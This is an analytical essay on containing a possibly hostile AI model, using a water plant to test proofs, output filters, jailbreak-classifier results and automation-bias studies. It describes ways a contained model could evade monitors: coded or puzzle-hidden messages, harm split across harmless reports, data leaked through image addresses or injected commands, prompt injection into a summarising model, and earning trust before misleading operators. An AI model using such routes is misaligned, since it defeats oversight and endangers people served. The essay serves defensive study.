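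Past errors in these methods give some reason for caution. In 1992, Rushby reported that the method for proving complete separation had survived close scrutiny with minor corrections. A related technique for verifying systems with a few permitted channels was subtly flawed. It involved removing those channels and proving that the remaining parts were isolated. Goguen and Meseguer claimed in 1982 to treat chains such as model, filter and controller rigorously, but Rushby notes that their method was incorrect and that they recognised this in their next paper. He also argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for proving such policies was wrong, and he checked his replacement by computer.

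Specialists therefore made repeated mistakes about diagrams with only three or four boxes. Computer checking makes an error in the steps of a proof much less likely, but it cannot show whether engineers chose the right definition. The first attempt at chains used the wrong one.

A proof can also miss a channel because the description it relies on leaves out part of the machine. Rushby gives an example from the Bell–LaPadula model. An early application of the model to a real operating system included commands for changing the table of access permissions, and two of them leaked information because the model did not include the table itself as a place where information could be stored. A containment filter has similar places, such as its log, its count of rejected messages and the last setting it accepted. If the description omits them, the real filter may exceed a limit of 4 bits an hour even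 when the proof of that limit contains no mistakes.

A proof about an early design may no longer hold once engineers add detail. For example, the first diagram might show the filter as one box, which engineers later divide into a parser, a rule checker, a log and a buffer. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) studies when this kind of change preserves what was proved about the original diagram, under several definitions of noninterference. Until someone has checked that the proof still holds for the actual design, it should not count as evidence about the finished equipment.

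Clymer and colleagues considered the more ambitious goal of formally proving that an AI model itself will behave acceptably. They rated such proofs as potentially very strong but impractical, and they knew of no formal property that would be sufficient. Verifying a containment design is much easier, because the proofs concern a fibre, a short list and a tank of water, and can treat the model as a black box that might send anything. However, Clymer and colleagues doubted that isolation could support very capable systems, since most intellectual work requires interaction with the world.

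They also expected the weakest point of a formal argument to be whether its assumptions hold in reality. At the water plant, the assumption that most needs evidence is probably that demand never exceeds 1.5. Ten years of river measurements, including the worst storms, would support the safety guarantee more than a second proof of the same formula.

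## Why a fixed filter cannot vouch for free-form output

A filter can check everything that matters about a chlorine setting, because the setting is a number and the rule for the tank needs only numbers. The filter for the 500-token report receives a string of characters, but the harm depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what those readers already have.

### One sentence at two plants

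Suppose the report includes the sentence "Close valve 7 until Thursday." This is routine at a plant where valve 7 feeds an empty tank, but dangerous at one where it is the only supply to a hospital. A filter that checks only the sentence must either pass it at both plants or block it at both, so it is wrong at one of them. An operator who knows the valve might question the advice, while a program that turns recommendations into commands would close it. A list of pipe depths means little to most people but could help a saboteur who already has a map of the network.

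Harm is a function H(s, r, w) of the string s, the reader r and the state of the world w, but the filter computes only F(s). If the same s is harmless in one situation and harmful in another, no F is right in both. The rule for the tank avoids this problem because the filter gets the relevant part of w, the chlorine reading, directly from the plant. For a page of prose, the filter would need data on the pipework, the week's maintenance and what each reader knows.

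Builders of learned filters face the same difficulty. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, for screening prompts to language models. Topics such as cyber abuse and self-harm each include both harmful and legitimate uses, so the classifier's builders wrote down the behaviour to block in each topic and the contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support. This helps when the text reveals its context, but the sentence about valve 7 doesn't indicate which plant it is for.

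Several papers argue that no filter, however good, could fully solve the problem. Their arguments rest on quite different assumptions, some of which fit a contained AI system much better than others.

### Programs that no checker can judge

The oldest argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, and applies most directly when the model's output is code. Suppose the model sends the plant a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens every valve if it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the 1740s that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A filter would have to settle that question to determine for certain whether the program would ever open the valves.

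Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a program could apply the procedure to itself and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicted. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues extended this result to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I. A checker that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such checker exists. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

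Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that strict containment of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best human minds, is impossible. They assumed such a system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. However, they also reached a much weaker conclusion than their title suggests, noting that engineers make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers, which in the best case would leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero.

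*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for judging arbitrary programs but does not rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a program that prints one fixed sentence and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers could also design an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER accepted that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

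Another reply is that real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle follow any program until the program stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it repeats forever. This is correct but of little practical use, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192, or about 10^2466, possible states.

### Rejecting what the filter cannot prove safe

The best defense of a containment filter is that it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It can pass the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. For example, a filter could reject any program that contains a loop or calls itself. The remaining programs can't repeat instructions forever, so they all stop. This filter would reject the search for an unusual even number, but also a harmless program that uses a loop to add up the day's chlorine readings.

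In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to whole AI systems. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model behaves acceptably, but argue that engineers can make acceptable systems by building them from a finite set of proven operations and requiring every system to stop. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking even one finite system can take impractically long, and that no algorithm can certify a property across every possible finite system. The second point matters most for an AI system that rewrites itself.

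Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can at once be infallible, accept every safe system and finish in a practical time. The paper is a single-author preprint, but this part relies on long-established theorems. A filter that rejects by default gives up on accepting every safe program from the start, so the result describes a drawback of this approach and does not show that it fails.

A filter that rejects whatever it cannot establish is safe can also reject safe output, as happens in Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, lets people load small programs called eBPF extensions. Before an extension runs, a verifier follows its possible paths and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and collected 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected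 a safe program. In 27 cases, the developers had to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. One caching tool that in principle needed only two programs ended up as seven. Nine of the changes worked around bugs in the verifier itself. These figures do not give a rejection rate, because the study collected only cases where the verifier had rejected a safe program.

At the water plant, the model would bear most of this burden. It could run a copy of the verifier on its own side of the diode and rewrite its code until it passed, so no return path would be needed to report rejections. The model could also do the hard reasoning and attach a proof for the filter to check, as *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes for advanced AI and Sun's *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* proposes for Linux.

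However, the Linux verifier checks exactly defined properties, such as whether a program stays within its own memory and eventually stops. Jia and colleagues explain that it guards against programming errors that could crash or hang the kernel, and that in practice such systems are no longer meant to serve untrusted users. A containment filter has to assume that the programmer may be hostile, and a program could pass all the Linux checks and still close the hospital's valve.

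To cover that case, engineers would have to define safety for the plant, as they did for the tank. They could define it for commands and perhaps for short control programs. But nobody has a definition of safety for reports in English that is precise enough to use in a proof, so a filter that rejected everything unproven would reject every report.

### Judging text by its meaning

Most text filters try to judge what a text means. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes, from rules about form, such as a ban on certain words. They argue that rules about meaning face a limit even when every text is short, so their result does not depend on unlimited computing power.

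The proof relies on private codes. Suppose the filter permits some reports and forbids others. For any permitted report, a reader might have a code in which it stands for a forbidden one, and that reader would receive the forbidden content. A filter that must block forbidden content however the reader recovers it would have to reject the permitted report too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted report, so the filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

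The theorem requires a model that can write in the code, a reader who may know it, and a filter that has no information about which codes the reader knows. The last two conditions make the theorem less worrying for the water plant. Its operators have not agreed on a code with the model, and a coded sentence has no effect on people who cannot decode it. The proof also requires the filter to reject a report because some reader might conceivably decode it, which is far stricter than any practical standard.

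The result is more worrying when the reader is an accomplice. It could also matter when the reader is a copy of the same model, since two copies might interpret a phrase in the same unusual way without having communicated. This is speculative, but a good reason not to use a copy of the contained model to read its reports.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers filters that receive only the output. It does not strictly apply to a filter that also receives the request. They do not consider filters that use the model's internal activity, although they doubt that anyone could guarantee such a filter's reliability. Anthropic's 2026 filters use both the request and the model's internal activity, so this theorem alone does not show that those filters must fail.

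### Harm from harmless parts

Their other main objection applies even to a filter that classifies every individual message correctly. Suppose Monday's report recommends taking the backup chlorine pump apart for its annual service on Thursday, and Tuesday's report recommends stopping the main pump for calibration the same day. Each recommendation is sensible by itself, but a plant that follows both will send out untreated water. A filter that checks each report separately would pass both.

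A filter that stored earlier reports might catch this example, but it would have much more to check. A year of daily reports contains 66,430 pairs and about eight million groups of three. Even a filter that checked all of them would miss parts from elsewhere, such as a maintenance plan the staff had already written.

Glukhov and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who collect harmless pieces from a model in separate conversations and assemble them. They point out that such a person must know how the pieces fit together. Someone who asks for the alphabet and arranges the letters into a dangerous recipe must already have the recipe. This limits the danger from human readers, but a program that acts on messages can combine them without anyone planning it. At the plant, scheduling software could book both pump jobs for Thursday because the reports recommended them.

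They allow an exception for a model limited to a list of inputs and outputs approved in advance, because the provider could in principle check every combination. They describe such a model as little more than a large lookup table. Checking the combinations could also take an enormous amount of work, as with the 8 × 10^28 daily sequences of chlorine settings.

### Puzzles that outlast the filter

A release buffer gives the filter more time to judge each message. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study what a filter can do with a given amount of computing. Its proofs rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

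In a typical puzzle, the solver squares a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if n = 33, starting with 2 and squaring five times gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, and because (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, the maker can replace 32 with its remainder after dividing by 20, which is 12. The result, 2^12, is 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33.

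The shortcut saves almost nothing here, but it saves nearly all the work when t is a billion and the primes are hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers generally believe, but have not proved, that everyone else has to do the squarings in order, because each one uses the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters on prompts. They construct a model and a set of harmful prompts, and prove that no filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model. Each harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. More generally, ordinary text can carry hidden information that a filter cannot distinguish from normal variation in wording.

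The theorem would not rule out a filter with enough extra time. If the model needs a minute to solve the puzzle, a filter that has one second will fail, but one that has an hour could do the same work 60 times over. Adding processors would not help in the same way, because the squarings cannot run in parallel. The theorem concerns messages going into the model, so delaying the output gives the filter no extra time to check them. The plant would have to delay its operators' questions as well. Ball and colleagues also ask how anyone would know that a filter as powerful as the model was trustworthy.

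A buffer helps less against their theorem about outputs, which covers filters that run for longer than the model itself, provided they still finish in a practical time. Because the model only has to make the puzzle, it can make one that takes longer to solve than any such filter can run. If each squaring takes a microsecond, 3.6 billion of them fill the hour between two chlorine settings. Increasing the number to 10^15 would add hardly any work for the model, but the filter would need about 32 years, which is too long for any useful release schedule.

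The proof is weakest in its account of how such an output would do harm. An "oracle" that stands for the outside world determines whether an output is harmful, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Ball and colleagues define an oracle that finds the puzzle's answer, however long that would take a computer, and sets the level of harm based on that answer. Nothing at a water plant works this way. The theorem therefore shows that no practical filter can handle every conceivable way an output might do harm, but not that a filter must miss a chlorine overdose or any other harm that engineers can define.

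Ball and colleagues concede that their main construction is contrived, but warn that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts on a blockchain. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The warning is reasonable, but it does not show how likely such an attack on a filter is.

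Their more natural example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients. At the water plant, the model might recommend a new pipe coating that passes every test but releases a toxin after ten years. In both cases the filter lacks knowledge more than computing power, and another hour in the buffer would not provide it. Staff could use the hour to consult an expert, who might not have that knowledge either.

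The short list of chlorine settings avoids the puzzles because it allows only four bits of output an hour. At that rate, sending a single 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography, would take about three weeks, and the controller would still only adjust the dose.

### What learned classifiers catch

None of these theorems predicts how often a real filter will fail. The most detailed recent measurements are in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A constitutional classifier learns from artificial examples that its developers generate from written rules, called a constitution. The rules in these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

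Anthropic's original system, from 2025, used one classifier to check prompts and another to check outputs. It refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs. Further tests showed that people could get past it, partly because the output classifier did not have access to the user's request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the output alongside the request while the model is still generating it.

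The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more compute than the older pair, so they built a two-stage version. A small classifier screens everything, and a larger one checks the roughly 10 per cent of traffic the small one flags. The final "production-grade" version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes while writing, so it needs almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

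Participants tested the systems by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get a model to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a strategy produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as complete as an unguarded model's answer. The table gives their results, including the computing power each system used relative to their version of the older system.

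| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production-grade version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

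The drop in compute is large and convincing, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production-grade version were no better than the oldest system, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage version, testers would find one or none almost half the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards for testers partway through.

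The number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries counts successful strategies, and one strategy can get many harmful answers past the filter, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful answers that the filter misses. A separate test on about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts gives a closer estimate: about 1.4 per cent succeeded against the best probe used alone. The share of harmful answers that the probe missed would be higher if some of the attempts never produced anything harmful. The test also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the answer at any point, which Cunningham and colleagues say may understate the success rate. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone.

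The refusal rates include correct refusals, so they are only an upper limit on false refusals. The rate for the production-grade version comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, while the classifier ran in the background. If the classifier refused 0.05 per cent of reports, a plant that received one a day would lose about one every five and a half years. But nobody has measured the rate on reports about water treatment.

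Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production-grade version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Independent results would carry more weight than tests run by the developer. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government testers and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking various versions. They also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so.

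Filters can also make a successful attack less useful, because a person who gets past them may receive a worse answer. Two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the loss varied between attacks and that new attacks could probably preserve more of the model's ability.

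### When the model is the opponent

In all these tests, the opponent was a person trying to get a model to help with something forbidden. A containment filter must handle a model that may choose a harmful output by itself, so the results may not carry over. When a person is the opponent, the request often helps an exchange classifier detect the harm. But if an operator asks for the daily water report and the model inserts bad advice, the request is innocent. A classifier trained on weapons content would also probably not flag a recommendation about valves.

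The second-stage classifier is a version of Claude that guards another version of Claude, so the two could have the same blind spots. The probe relies on the internal activity of the model it monitors, and these experiments did not test whether a model could deliberately produce activity that looked harmless.

A probe is also awkward to combine with a diode. If it runs on the model's side, an AI system that has taken over its own computer could switch it off or change its result. If it runs on the reader's side, the model's internal numbers have to cross the link. The example model that Cunningham and colleagues use to estimate a probe's computation has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or about 188,000 per token. A 500-token report would then need about 94 million extra numbers, while the report itself contains at most 8,300 bits. The model could influence all of these numbers, and the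 receiving program would have to handle them safely.

A contained model has one disadvantage compared with human testers, who saw the response to each attempt and could adjust the next one. Behind a one-way link, the model does not learn which of its reports the filter passed unless the operators' later questions reveal it. It would have to succeed without practice or work out in advance how the filter would respond.

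### A thousand messages at one miss in a thousand

A filter that rarely misses a harmful message can still become unreliable when the model keeps trying. Suppose it misses one harmful message in 1,000 and the model sends 1,000 of them. If the misses are independent, the filter catches all of them with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so at least one gets through with a probability of about 63 per cent. If the model sends one harmful report a day, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 31 per cent. With a miss rate of 1.4 per cent, the chance passes one half after 50 messages.

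For a filter to have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing any of 1,000 harmful messages, its miss rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to catch about 300,000 varied harmful messages in testing without a single miss. Even then, the result would apply only to messages similar to those tested.

Misses may well not be independent. A deterministic filter always gives the same result for the same message. If the model chooses one harmful message at random and sends it 1,000 times, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the filter blocks every copy and a 0.1 per cent chance that it passes them all. The average number of misses is one, as it is when misses are independent, but failures are much rarer and far worse when they happen. Real messages would probably fall between these two cases, because similar harmful reports are likely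 to get similar results.

A model that chooses its messages carefully can do much better than either calculation suggests. The figure of one in 1,000 is an average over some collection of harmful messages, and a hostile model has no reason to pick from that collection at random. If it can predict the filter's verdicts, it needs only one message that passes, so the average doesn't indicate its chance of success. Predicting a fixed filter's verdicts gets easier over time because its weaknesses stay the same. Retraining the filter could remove known weaknesses, but it might also introduce new ones.

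Independence matters again when engineers add a second filter. If two filters each miss one harmful message in 1,000, and their misses are independent, one harmful message in a million gets past both. If the second filter misses half of the messages that the first one misses, one in 2,000 gets past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores from their two external classifiers were more alike than the scores from the probe and the larger classifier. They think this explains why adding the probe helped more than adding another classifier. This is some evidence that different kinds of filter make different mistakes, but it falls well short of showing that the mistakes are independent, as they must be to justify multiplying the two miss rates.

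## How passed text acts through the people and software that read it

A report that passes the filter has no effect until a person, a program or another model reads it. The AI can then affect the plant through that reader, even though the designers gave it no direct connection. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even perfect confinement leaves this problem, because "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

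### An operator who follows the advice

In the advisory placement, the AI affects the chlorine dose through an operator who sets the dial, rather than through a wire to the pump. For example, the AI might recommend in its seven o'clock report that the dose be cut from 1.2 to 0.6 mg/L because the river is clear, and the engineer on duty might follow the advice.

This is worse than the control placement in one respect, because a person who turns the dial by hand bypasses the filter. In the control placement, with 0.9 mg/L in the tank, the filter would have rejected any setting below 0.8. Engineers could build the same minimum into the pump's own controller, where it would apply to people too.

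Medicine has real cases of text acting through a reader. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Programs that execute the text

Software can act on a message that nobody has decided to trust. Sometimes this is deliberate, as when a plant runs a program that turns the report's recommendations into commands. The plant then has a control placement, even if its diagrams still show the link as advisory.

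Other programs execute text by accident. An archiving program might build a command by joining the word "save" to the report's title. If the title contains a semicolon followed by a second command, many systems will run both. A spreadsheet may treat any cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula. A program that displays the report as a web page may fetch an image from an address in the text, and the model can put data in that address. The request goes out over the office's ordinary internet connection, so opening the report could send that data to a stranger's server.

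Programmers know how to prevent most of this. A database program can receive a command and a piece of text separately, so that it stores the text without interpreting it, and a plain-text viewer displays text without fetching anything.

### A second model as the reader

Language models lack this separation between commands and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model has to infer which parts to obey. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to treat part of a document as an instruction. Developers train models to ignore such text, which makes the attack less reliable but still possible.

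Suppose the plant's managers have a second model summarise the daily reports, and this model can also send emails and order chemicals. The contained model could add an instruction for the summariser to order half the usual amount of chlorine. An engineer who read the instruction would probably find it odd, but the managers read the summary instead of the full report. How much harm the instruction can do depends on the summariser's permissions. If the summariser cannot order anything or send emails, the worst it can do is produce a misleading summary.

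A model may also believe what it reads. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that audit software for security flaws rely too much on assurances from another program. It tests remedies that researchers first tried on people, such as having the model commit to an answer before it sees the other program's findings.

### How the effects get back

Suppose one diode carries chlorine readings to the model and another carries its daily report to the engineer. Monday's report recommends raising the dose from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/L. If the engineer does so, the tank's chlorine level rises from 0.9 to about 1.3 mg/L by the evening of a clear day; otherwise it stays at 0.9. The model can therefore infer from Tuesday's readings whether the engineer took the advice.

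This return path carries very little information. Whether the engineer followed the advice gives one bit a day, and a choice among 16 doses gives at most four. The engineer's next question can carry much more, up to about 500 bits in 30 tokens. A question like "Are you sure about the dose?" also reveals that the engineer has doubts.

The model can learn how to persuade its reader even from a slow feedback loop. Suppose the engineer follows nine in ten recommendations that sound certain and six in ten that sound tentative. To be reasonably confident that the rates differ, the model would need to try each style about 30 times, which would take two months of daily reports. A chatbot with thousands of users could collect the same evidence in minutes.

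The loop can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an AI system that predicted company profits in a market where investors and customers reacted to the predictions. When people could see a prediction, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. By the same formula, predicting 7.8 next time would lead to 8.9, and repeating this brings the prediction towards 10.5. A prediction of 10.5 is exactly right, but only because people act on it, and anyone who judged the system by its record would have good reason to trust it more.

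### What a memory reset removes

Staff can weaken the loop by resetting the AI system after each session, so that every report starts from the same stored copy. The reset has to cover every file the system can write, including notes on its own computer, and the system must not be able to block it. A thorough reset removes the model's record of its earlier reports and of how people responded, so the model can no longer track which style of advice worked.

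However, the dose at the plant carries over from one day to the next. If the model receives the current dose each morning and always recommends 0.1 less, an engineer who follows the advice will take the dose from 1.2 to 0.5 in seven days. The model doesn't need to remember the plan, because the current dose shows how far the plan has progressed. The reset also restores the same model every morning, with the same tendency to recommend a cut.

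Staff may also give the missing history back to the model. A model that receives 60 days of readings and doses can estimate what it would have advised each day, since the same model wrote those reports, and compare this with what the engineer did. But if staff withhold the history, the model can't notice that a sensor has been drifting for a month. Retraining the model on plant records would restore the information more permanently. A reset also doesn't erase the engineer's memory of how often the reports have been right.

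Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a system to forget, but they also considered it crucial that it be concerned only with the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that were each safe but dangerous in combination. A reset removes information from the model but leaves any goal that extends beyond the session.

### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They first released the preprint in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and later added a follow-up survey. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, supported the research.

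The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a person, and then rated the position again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that had discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot.

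The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale. The lead over coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other figures pool the AI conversations from all three.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
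| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

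The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive the conversation was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

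In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinions faded. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

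A chlorine operator differs from the participants, who were paid strangers discussing questions that no instrument could settle, with at most £1 to lose. An operator can check a meter, knows the plant and may be responsible for a town's water. Knowledge seemed to help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the operator expects the reports to be useful and reads one every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Even an effect that fades over months could matter a lot if the operator changes the dose within the hour.

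The experiment with the slowed AI is the most relevant because a containment design can restrict how much a model writes and how often. The slowed AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, roughly the length of a 500-token report, and was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A length limit could remove the AI's advantage over experts but leave it quite persuasive. A one-way report also gives the model no replies to adapt to, but none of the experiments tested persuasion without a conversation.

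### Wrong advice and trained readers

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, is closer to the operator's situation. The bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software doesn't flag. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on incorrect alerts and overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert. A contained model could exploit people's tendency to miss unflagged problems by leaving a warning out of its report, and an output filter would have nothing to reject.

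Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. When the advice came from an AI and the cadets could check the answer themselves, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

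Those percentages understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the analysis was limited to wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot establish this, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did. Both groups also rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, so teaching operators to be suspicious could lead them to reject even more correct advice.

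*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A hostile model could build trust in the same way, by giving good advice for months before sending a misleading report.

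Some people who agree with wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. Thirteen doctors handled 260 simulated consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent if they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all cases, the AI improved the doctors' accuracy, although one of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

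Evidence from people's ordinary work is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their jobs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors' notes showed no sign that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. But that analysis looked for changes in the notes and did not test how doctors respond to wrong advice.

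The closest setting to the water plant is a simulated formaldehyde plant in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). The study tested four kinds of control-room support on 92 participants, mostly engineering students, and gave one group an AI assistant. But the scenarios involved equipment faults rather than bad advice.

### Safeguards on the reader's side

The operator can compare the report with an independent instrument. At the water plant, this could be a chlorine meter whose display does not depend on the model's computer. People use such checks more when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An operator can check a recommended dose against the meter and the tank formula in a minute, but cannot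 check advice about a new pipe coating that way.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of something similar. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and the average rating that three other language models gave each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much the ratings helped. The three rating models are also less independent of ChatGPT than a chlorine meter would be.

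Operators also have to notice the instrument. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, a group whose system filtered out unimportant alarms made fewer errors than the other group in the hardest scenario. This was one of about 30 comparisons between the groups, so the difference may be due to chance.

Asking the operator to write down a dose before opening the report adds almost no work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that deciding first reduces over-reliance. This may be one reason the cadets, who always decided first, followed wrong advice so rarely.

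Two-person approval, like a second filter, helps only if the two people make different mistakes. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were wrong 54.5 per cent of the time, so two of them judging independently would both have been wrong about 30 per cent of the time. But the same suggestion could mislead both, so the second person should work from the plant's instruments without reading the report. This safeguard is supported by reasoning rather than experiment, because none of these experiments tested pairs of readers.

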